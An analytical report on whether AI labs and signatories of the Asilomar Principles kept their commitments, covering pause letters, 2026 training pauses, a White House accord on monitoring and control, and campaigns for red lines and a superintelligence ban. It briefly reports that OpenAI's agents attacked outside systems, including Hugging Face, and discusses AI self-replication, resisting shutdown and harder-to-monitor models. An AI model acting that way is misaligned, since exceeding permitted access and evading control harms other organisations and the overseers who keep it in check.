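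The tenets have become less prominent. In the PDF of its 2025 report, the Partnership writes that its community helps it "uphold the tenets that guide us". The matching sentence in the web version, Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*, mentions only "positive outcomes for people and society". The difference could be a copy-editor's decision and doesn't prove much.

The organisation has also become more involved in policymaking than its founders said it would. It recommended special visas for AI researchers, citing its tenets on open research and broad benefit. In 2025 it contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and published three reports on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One of the reports covered when to monitor agents for failures in real time.

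### From guidance to checking

The Partnership's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) covers foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products build on. The guidance is voluntary, but the Partnership has since begun to check whether companies follow some of its recommendations. For the Partnership's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see what 13 model providers had disclosed about the effects of their models. They graded progress since 2025 on four practices.

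| Practice | Leading providers | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on how people use the models | Significant | "Limited" in one table, "moderate" in another |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

Providers now publish more about usage and possible effects on jobs, but the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, for example, but the extent of most other misuse is unknown. They have published no research on the risk of abuse among the workers who supply their data. Pratt and Tanjaya also warn that companies increasingly give information to governments in private, so outsiders can't use it.

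This is the closest the Partnership has come to finding members in breach, since several of the largest model providers belong to it and pay for part of its work. But the summary grades groups of providers, so its table doesn't show which company lags. The study also measures whether providers follow recommended practices, not why they do, and a provider might publish usage data to satisfy a regulator or impress customers.

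In July 2026 the Partnership announced the Global AI Progress Hub, a public record of what organisations are doing to make AI responsible. It also announced an annual report to assess whether those actions work. "The responsible AI field does not lack principles," its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said in the announcement. "What it lacks is proof". The Partnership on AI (2026) plans to open the Hub to the public in spring 2027. Organisations will submit their own entries, and few are likely to report a failure, so the project's value will depend mostly on how far the annual report goes beyond those entries.

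### Members that changed a practice

The Partnership's best example of a member changing its practices is from 2022, when Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on data enrichment, the paid human work of labelling and checking the data that AI learns from. This example identifies the company, the practice and the guidance, so it is more specific than what Lyons offered in 2020. But the claim comes from the Partnership's own timeline, which doesn't describe DeepMind's earlier practices or give the number of workers who benefited.

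The timeline's other examples are weaker. Meta cited the Partnership's advice on publishing research when it released its language model OPT-175B in 2022, but it could have cited advice that it would have followed anyway. Sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, TikTok and the BBC, wrote case studies on how they applied the Partnership's framework for AI-generated media, which shows that they took the framework seriously enough to describe their work in its terms. The Partnership also says that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets technical standards for recording where an image or video came from, grew out of conversations at its 2019 meeting. If that is right, the meeting may matter more than any of the Partnership's guidance, though the companies could have had the same conversations elsewhere.

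None of these members gave up a product or a customer. Amazon and Microsoft did give up some sales in June 2020, when both announced a temporary halt to selling face recognition to American police. The announcements came during the largest protests in the country's history. The Partnership had taken no position on the subject and does not claim any credit in its timeline.

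## How Asilomar signatories acted on racing, self-improving AI and shared wealth

People signed the Asilomar Principles as individuals, so a company's conduct is evidence about the principles only if a signatory ran the company. Even then the evidence is imperfect, because boards, investors and governments also influence what a chief executive does.

When California endorsed the principles in 2018, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named Demis Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk among the signatories. It did not mention Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Yann LeCun or Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The announcement named only 11 of more than 3,800 signatories, so these four may have signed too. FLI's *Participants & Attendees Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists Altman and Amodei, but people could attend without signing.

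| Person | Evidence that he signed | Company whose conduct can count |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | FLI names him | Google DeepMind, which he heads, though he answers to Google |
| Elon Musk | FLI names him | xAI |
| Yoshua Bengio | FLI names him | None; he led an academic institute |
| Sam Altman | Attended; signature not established | OpenAI, if he signed |
| Dario Amodei | Attended; signature not established | Anthropic, if he signed |
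| Yann LeCun | Attended; signature not established | None; he led Facebook's AI laboratory, not Facebook |
| Ilya Sutskever | Not established | Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded in 2024 and has run since July 2025, if he signed; not OpenAI, where he was never chief executive |

OpenAI and Anthropic were responsible for most of the relevant events of 2026. Their conduct is worth comparing with the clauses, but it shows how a signatory acted only if the company's chief executive signed.

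### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) repeats, almost word for word, clause 20's call to manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", and criticises the industry because this "is not happening". It does not cite clause 5, on racing, although it describes laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race". Clause 5 would not have supported its demand that all laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, because the clause asks only for cooperation on safety standards.

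Bengio signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023), and so did Musk. Altman and Hassabis did not. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). That May, Altman and Hassabis, but not Musk, signed the 22-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which did not call for a pause.

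A common objection was that a pause would let other countries catch up. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by building a powerful system they may be unable to control. The reply is reasonable if all the leading laboratories stop together, but a laboratory that stopped alone could easily lose a lead of a few months.

No leading laboratory announced that it would stop. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed instead to political results: the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. The letter may have contributed to all of these, but ChatGPT had been public since the previous November and politicians had their own reasons to pay attention.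 A year after the letter, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) still described the race as "out-of-control and unregulated".

By 19 July 2023, less than four months after the letter asked for a six-month pause, Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI. He presented it as a bid to "understand the universe" and prevent human extinction, Fortune (2023) reported. Founding a company didn't break the terms of the pause, which applied to training systems stronger than GPT-4. But xAI had existed as a Nevada company since 9 March, about two weeks before the letter, so Musk was preparing to compete with the leading companies when he called for them to halt. Latecomers like him had the most to gain from a halt. He may still have sincerely wanted the pause, but he can't have founded xAI in response to its failure.

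### Competing without common standards

Rival laboratories often share founders, which Clause 5 doesn't forbid. Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and led the teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3 before he co-founded Anthropic, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*.

Fast releases alone are also poor evidence. A company that launches a model every three months after thorough automated tests may take fewer risks than one that launches one a year and barely tests it. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* reports that OpenAI suspended training to improve its protections after its agents attacked outside systems, then announced more powerful models in the following months. Whether that was too soon depends on what the company fixed in between, which outsiders can't see.

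The best evidence on clause 5 comes from OpenAI, which said on 30 November 2026 that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). OpenAI had an interest in saying so, because it was arguing for common rules. It can also read its competitors' published safety policies, though these don't show how carefully the companies carry them out. If laboratories had been actively cooperating on standards since 2017, they would know more about each other's practices.

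OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) said the companies then decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

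The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. An AI company could leave a purely private body or never join. Musk's xAI, the only frontier developer that an established signatory runs outright, is not among the three companies named, so it would start outside the body.

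Cooperation also carries a legal and political risk. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would protect them from competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His agency is investigating several leading AI companies. If three market leaders write the standards for everyone else, they can expect scrutiny from him, even if the standards are good.

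### Plans to automate AI research

Clause 22 covers systems designed to improve themselves rapidly. When the drafters wrote it, no company had set a date for building one. The Decoder (2026) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could build its own successor, which is close to what the drafters had in mind.

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later described the goal more cautiously. They expected that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of the company's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. The Decoder left open whether their caution had technical or social reasons.

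The clause on self-improving AI still applies when people do some of the work. Suppose AI does 80% of the work on each new model and people do the rest. If AI's share becomes almost instant, development goes about five times faster, at a pace set by the human work. This is much safer than full automation because people still have a chance to notice a problem and stop.

Altman's views on stopping superintelligence have changed more clearly. In a 2023 post, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that stopping its creation would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They said the benefits were so large, and the costs falling so fast, that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control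 over its future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since the first is about stopping everybody and the second is about what OpenAI itself would do. But they are in tension, because a company that thinks the technology is coming anyway has much less reason to hold back.

### The pauses and proposals of 2026

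On 28 July 2026 staff at the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 of them, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The statement was easier to sign than the 2023 letter, because it asked for the ability to slow down later and did not specify what should trigger a slowdown. But the signatures matter more, because the signatories included people who decide what their companies train, while most people who signed in 2023 had no laboratory to pause.

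OpenAI then paused training twice. According to The Rundown AI, it reported in late August that it had halted reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. It later wrote that this had a "real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

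Also in September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that AI could advance faster than researchers' ability to understand and control it. Altman agreed publicly and supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Company heads rarely endorse a competitor's call to slow down, although public agreement alone does not commit a company to doing so.

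Amodei went further on 30 November, saying Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next system, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), he said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no particular incident had prompted it. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

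That waiting period is the most direct attempt so far to implement clause 22, and its effect depends on how fast the cycle runs. If each generation takes 180 days to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen it by up to 47%. However fast the models became, the wait would limit them to at most 26 cycles a year. The rule therefore adds little delay today and would matter most in the runaway case that worried the drafters. Anthropic would also be most tempted to drop it then. Two weeks may also be too short to find a well-hidden fault.

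OpenAI published its own proposal hours later. Developers would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. Pachocki had argued for shared measures of progress in an essay eight days before the proposal.

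The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to each correct next word. A model that typically gives the right word a 1 in 20 chance has a perplexity of 20, and lower scores are better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress.

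A numerical limit would be much better than "strict safety and control measures", but perplexity has obvious weaknesses. It depends on the test text and on how the software divides that text into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both. It also has no natural human level, which a rule about how far AI may exceed people would need. And reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of text. OpenAI thought that kind of training risky enough to halt in August, yet a limit on perplexity alone might not have detected it. The company also proposes using other evaluations, and the limit would probably have to rely mostly on those.

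Amodei and OpenAI disagree about who should enforce such limits. Amodei called on the same day for legislation requiring risk assessments and independent testing. Punto Informatico pointed out that the post by Altman and Brockman doesn't mention laws or government action.

### The White House accord

The US government has preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The six companies include Google and Musk's SpaceX, which are linked to two Asilomar signatories.

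The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors to check it again, and have independent directors review the results and make the company fix any problems. The first layer is meant to cover biological, chemical and cyber risks and to stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways. The accord doesn't list self-improvement separately. It has no formal enforcement, although Baker Botts noted that Trump called it "morally binding".

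CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and companies added dates on 3 December. Each company is to have its internal team and outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim to" have its independent directors meet by the end of January to review compliance. The order is a little odd, since the auditor may start a month before the standards exist and the directors may review compliance on the day the standards are adopted. Anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor.

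### Money for shared prosperity

The established signatories have left much less of a record on clause 15. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million when it was a non-profit, some of it before the Asilomar conference. OpenAI was developing AI, so the money may have helped to create wealth, but it didn't share any out.

The largest sums come from the OpenAI Foundation, which Altman doesn't own. Divided among the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, its $25 billion pledge comes to about $3 each, and the $1 billion in grants for the year from March 2026 to about 12 cents. Nobody proposes to divide the money that way, and spending it on curing a disease could do far more good. But the sums are very small next to what most readings of "shared broadly" would require. *The Windfall Clause* proposed a contract that would have made such payments obligatory, but it remains a proposal.

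Altman would probably answer that OpenAI shares prosperity mainly through its products. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that he and Pachocki, in a joint post, repeated the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity and rejected full automation, partly because it would be unfulfilling. For this clause, the more important reason to reject it is economic. Most people get their share of prosperity as wages. If AI assists workers, part of the gain may reach them through their pay, but if it replaces them, they depend on money from taxes or gifts.

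### Sorting the record

| Conduct | Clause | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and Musk sign the 2023 pause letter | 5 | Consistent | A joint pause would have given every laboratory time for safety work |
| Hassabis does not sign it | 5 | Undecidable | Laboratories can cooperate on standards without pausing |
| Musk founds xAI | 5 | Undecidable | The clause allows competition, so a breach would need evidence of corners cut |
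| Laboratories led by Hassabis and Musk reach late 2026 without common standards | 5 | Inconsistent | Nearly ten years of active cooperation should have produced some |
| Google helps plan a standards body | 5 | Consistent | This is cooperation on standards, though it has yet to bind anyone |
| OpenAI sets a date for an autonomous AI researcher | 22 | Undecidable, even if Altman signed | The clause permits such systems under strict control, and a date reveals nothing about the controls |
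| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 22 | Undecidable, even if Altman signed | The controls failed, but the agents may not count as "designed to" improve themselves |
| OpenAI's pauses; Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | 22 | Consistent, if Altman and Amodei signed | Both companies gave up time to improve control |
| Google and SpaceX sign the accord | 22 | Undecidable | Nobody has yet audited the controls |
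| Musk's $38 million | 15 | Undecidable | The gift paid for AI development |
| The OpenAI Foundation's pledges | 15 | Undecidable, even if Altman signed | The direction is right, but the clause sets no amount |

The fact that only one rating is "inconsistent" does little to show that the signatories kept their commitments. Vague clauses are hard to break, so most of the conduct that looks bad is rated "undecidable". The one clear failure concerns clause 5, and the laboratories share the blame for it, since none of them could have agreed on common standards alone.

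### Whether a careful developer must stay at the frontier

People who fear advanced AI but build it anyway usually argue that others will build it regardless, and that only a company at the frontier can study the most dangerous systems, set an example and get governments to listen. OpenAI's Charter made this argument in 2018, and Anthropic used the same argument in 2026 when it replaced its promise to pause.

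The events of 2026 give the defence some support. In 2023 thousands of people outside the laboratories asked for a pause and didn't get one. In 2026 Amodei, who runs a frontier developer, asked for a slower pace, and a competitor publicly agreed. The comparison is imperfect, because by then the models were far more capable and OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company. OpenAI might have paused even if Amodei had said nothing, and its August halt came before his essay.

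Every competitor can use this defence. Musk founded xAI to prevent human extinction. Amodei left OpenAI, whose Charter already promised safety, and founded Anthropic. These companies can't all be the careful one that makes the race safer, but each has a large financial reason to think it is.

A company that is more careful than its rivals can still raise the overall risk by joining a race, because its entry may make them hurry. Suppose an existing race has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. A more careful company joins, with a one in three chance of finishing first and a 12% risk of catastrophe if it does. If its rivals carry on as before, the overall risk falls to 14%. If they hurry and their own risk rises to 20%, the overall risk rises to about 17%. The newcomer lowers the overall risk only if its rivals' risk stays below 16.5%. These figures are invented, but the real dispute also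 depends on how rivals will react, which a founder doesn't know even if he is sure of his own caution.

The defence would be more convincing from a company that had said in advance when it would stop. OpenAI's pauses show that a leader can stop for weeks and remain a leader, which weakens the claim that any pause means losing influence. But OpenAI's safety framework allows adjustments if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, as The Rundown AI noted, and Anthropic's current policy has a similar exception. Pachocki's appeal for shared thresholds is meant to remove the need for such exceptions, but it does not specify which laboratories would take part, what would oblige them to slow down or who would check that they had.

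## The 2025 calls to prohibit superintelligence and set red lines

The people who signed the Asilomar Principles agreed on whom superintelligence should serve. In 2025, some of them asked governments to prohibit it, at least for now.

This change came in stages. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for anyone to stop work, so Altman and Hassabis could sign it without accepting a pause. But the comparison with nuclear war made voluntary promises look inadequate, since few people would rely on companies' good intentions to prevent such a war.

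In March 2024 researchers from China and Western countries agreed on a list of red lines, among them a limit on AI that copies or improves itself without human oversight. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) classes the list as addressed mainly to governments. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies pledged to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, but each company set its own thresholds and could change them later.

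### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the French centre's director, argued that countries unable to agree on what they want from AI must at least agree on "what AI must never do", according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025).

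The text contains no red lines. The campaign gives ten examples on its website but doesn't endorse any of them, because it wants scientists and diplomats to define the red lines.

| Example | What the rule would forbid | What would make it lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Letting AI make launch or critical command decisions | Nothing |
| Autonomous weapons | Using AI weapons to kill people | Meaningful human control and clear accountability |
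| Surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance | Nothing |
| Impersonation | Making users believe that an AI is a person | Disclosure |
| Children | Generating abuse material; hidden or manipulative contact with minors | Nothing |
| Persuasion | Manipulating large populations with AI that out-persuades human experts | Nothing |
| Cyberattacks | "Uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Controlled release |
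| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that helps people develop them | Nothing |
| Self-replication | AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without authorisation | Explicit human authorisation |
| Termination | AI that people can't shut down at once if they lose control of it | A reliable off switch |

Half of these examples are not red lines in the strict sense, because they allow the activity under some condition. For example, a company that deliberately set an AI to design its own successor could say that it had authorised the work. A critic could answer that the rule on self-improvement covers any system *capable* of improving itself without permission, even if it has permission this time. The wording allows both readings, and the second would forbid far more.

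The termination rule would also prohibit more than its supporters may expect. Read literally, it would forbid publishing the weights of any model that people might lose control of, because nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model at once. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its large models, has signed the call. This is consistent, since signing doesn't commit anyone to the examples, but Z.ai might object if diplomats adopted the termination rule.

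The campaign launched with more than 200 prominent supporters and now has over 300, along with more than 90 organisations. The individual supporters include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (the main prize in computer science) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Among the signatories are Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of deep learning; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; and several senior Chinese researchers, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University.

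Some employees of frontier developers signed the call, including Jakub Pachocki and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. The campaign's website features no chief executive of a frontier developer. The call was fairly easy for employees to sign because it asks governments to act and leaves open whether their employers' own plans would cross a line.

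### What governments had done by December 2026

The campaign proposed two ways to meet its deadline. The UN General Assembly could pass a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could announce talks on a treaty. No public sign of either had appeared by early December 2026.

The organisers had held six workshops in five countries within six months and met diplomats from more than 20 countries. They report that the same six dangers, including biological weapons, loss of control and mass manipulation, came up "independently" at every workshop. This agreement is encouraging, but the organisers convened all the workshops to discuss red lines, so the results were less independent than they might seem.

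The General Assembly's economic committee approved a draft resolution on AI in late November, by 79 votes to 57. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) gives 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47. Russia proposed the resolution, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors, and Brazil, China and India voted in favour. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

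The campaign had wanted a different resolution. This one expressly leaves out military uses, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). It concerns access to AI for developing countries, respect for human rights and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising the technology. Western governments objected most to the parts on sharing technology and aid, so their votes against it are weak evidence of their views on red lines. The European Union, which also objected to the draft, already bans some uses of AI.

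The Security Council debate that September is better evidence of how far apart the largest powers are. The American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI, while China's called for restrictions and close cooperation. The two countries had agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, but neither had to give anything up, since no government had wanted to hand that control to AI.

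Limits on autonomous weapons were harder to agree on, because armies want these weapons. A week of UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with countries agreeing to keep talking for two more years and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but they did not promise that it would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker text. The talks require consensus among 128 countries, a stricter standard than Asilomar's 90% rule, so a single objection can stop an agreement.

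U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Their bill is stricter than the main campaign for a ban, whose supporters would lift the prohibition if two conditions were met.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Unlike the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, the prohibition has no time limit. It also wouldn't stop work on AI in general. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute argued that AI tools could still help people flourish and solve pressing problems. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence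 Ban* appeared on 22 October 2025, which suggests that the Statement came out that day and that the September date on the institute's website is a mistake.

The number of signatures grew quickly. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, counted more than 29,000 in the first days. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 by 20 November 2025. A July 2026 copy of the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI's main website has since put the total at 134,015. Similar petitions may account for some of the later growth.

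The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Their range shows that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, but it is not evidence about whether anyone can control superintelligence. The organisers and the press did not name any head of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or xAI among the signatories. Amodei has since explained why he opposes a ban.

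FLI published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% agreed with the statement's position, 5% supported the status quo, and 31% chose neither. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about two points, so the sample was large enough. The wording is a bigger concern, because FLI was campaigning for one of the answers and few respondents would have thought much about superintelligence before. Mentioning cures for cancer first might have lowered the 64% figure, and mentioning extinction might have raised it. Even so, wording alone would not easily explain the 59-point gap between support for the statement's position and support for the status quo.

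### When a ban could end

The poll measured support for a ban, but the Statement's second condition requires support for ending one. The 31% in the middle might support or oppose ending it, and some of the 64% might change their minds once scientists had declared superintelligence safe. A new poll could measure this, but someone would first have to decide how much support counts as "strong". A bare majority is probably too little, since 51% could then expose the other 49% to a danger they had refused.

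It is also unclear which public would have to agree. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If superintelligence could endanger everyone, there is as much reason to ask people in Nigeria and Indonesia as people in Ohio. A worldwide poll is possible, but in many countries people can't speak freely to a pollster, and their governments would claim to answer for them.

Public opinion can also change again, but the decision may be irreversible. A government that lifts a ban on a food additive can restore it the next year. But if public support for superintelligence fell from 70% in March to 40% in September, someone might already have built it. The condition would work better if support had to last several years. It would also need some protection from the companies concerned, which could spend heavily on persuading people and might use AI to do so.

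The condition on scientific consensus raises similar questions about whose views count. In a survey of 1,000 AI researchers, including 100 safety specialists, 920 might say that superintelligence would be safe. If only 40 of the specialists were among the 920, there would be broad agreement overall, but most of the people who had studied the question would disagree. Giving the specialists the final word could also bias the result, since people often specialise in safety because they are already worried.

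Researchers could also agree with each other and still not satisfy the condition. If all 1,000 put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, they would all think that superintelligence would probably be safe, but few people would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing. The Statement sets no acceptable level of risk. It also requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, not just that it can be. That is partly a forecast of how companies and governments will behave, on which computer scientists have no special expertise.

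Evidence that superintelligence is safe might be hard to get while the ban lasted. Drug companies test a new medicine on a few people before they sell it to millions, but the ban would forbid even a small trial of superintelligence. Researchers could study weaker systems and try to prove that their methods would still work on stronger ones. If that turned out to be impossible, the ban would be permanent in practice. Many signatories would accept this, since they would rather not have a technology that nobody can show to be safe.

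The Statement names nobody to declare that its conditions have been met, and the choice would largely determine how long a ban lasted.

| Who declares the conditions met | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Each government for itself | The ban lasts until the least cautious capable state ends it |
| The UN Security Council | Any of the five permanent members can keep the ban in force |
| An international scientific panel | It could judge the evidence on safety, but has no claim to speak for the public |
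| National referendums | They could measure public support, but not safety |

A workable arrangement would probably need a scientific panel to judge whether the safety condition had been met and elected bodies to judge whether the public support condition had been met. Every state capable of building superintelligence would probably also have to agree in advance to accept their decisions. That agreement would be at least as hard to negotiate as the ban.

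### Whether a prohibition could work

#### Defining what is banned

The Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That definition is clear enough as an idea, but an inspector could apply it only after someone had built the system. A law would have to limit something measurable beforehand, such as the amount of computation used in training, and such limits go out of date. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, after five years a developer could reach that level with about 3% of the original amount and stay far below the limit.

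The red-lines campaign responds that scientists and diplomats should supply the definitions, and that they can build on companies' existing safety frameworks. It cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example, which is less reassuring now that Anthropic has rewritten its promise to pause. The frameworks show that people can write tests for dangerous abilities, but they don't show that companies will stop when a model passes them.

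Some critics think there is nothing to ban. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be enough. He dismisses the idea that the models will work out the rest themselves. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would do almost no good or harm, although a limit on computation could still hinder ordinary research. But developers are spending heavily on having AI improve AI, and a ban imposed only after proof that this can work would come too late.

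#### Checking compliance

The red-lines campaign proposes an international body that would write auditing rules and check companies in every country, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. National governments would license advanced systems and punish violations.

The comparison holds best for training very large models, which takes buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. It doesn't hold for most of the forbidden uses. Inspectors can't visit every laptop that might run a chatbot posing as a human, so rules against such uses would depend on ordinary policing.

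The campaign's precedents also vary in strength. It cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and which the Soviet Union violated for years with a huge secret programme. A third example, the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, is non-binding and passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, a split similar to the one over AI in November.

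#### States that cheat

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The campaign replies that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders, and that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to arms treaties during the Cold War.

Who is right depends mostly on what governments believe about controlling superintelligence. A government that values sole possession of a controlled superintelligence at 100, and the disaster of an uncontrolled one at minus 1,000, gains by cheating only if it thinks the chance of control is above about 91%, the point where the expected gain and loss are equal. A government that thinks the disaster would be no worse than minus 100 would cheat at any chance above 50%. So a country doesn't have to trust its rivals'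 honesty if it is confident they fear the technology too. But it still has to worry about a rival that is reckless, or that expects others to cheat and decides it may as well go first.

As safety research improves, governments will become more confident that they could control superintelligence, and more tempted to cheat on the Statement's proposed ban. The ban would therefore be hardest to enforce shortly before scientists reached the consensus needed to lift it.

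#### Lost benefits

Amodei also points to AI's benefits and believes that developers can build it safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and isn't a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of dice. He therefore thinks how people build AI matters at least as much as whether they do.

FLI replies that AI tools can provide most of the benefits without superintelligence. That may be true of better diagnosis or translation, but it is less certain for problems that human researchers have failed to solve for decades, where superintelligence might help most.

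However, even large benefits may not outweigh the risk. If superintelligence would save a million lives a year, delaying it for ten years would mean ten million deaths that it could have prevented. That is about 0.12% of the people alive today, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 800. These figures are invented, and critics would say that a delay reduces the risk only if people use the time well. But anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is several per cent needs a strong reason to believe that ten more years of research wouldn't reduce it.

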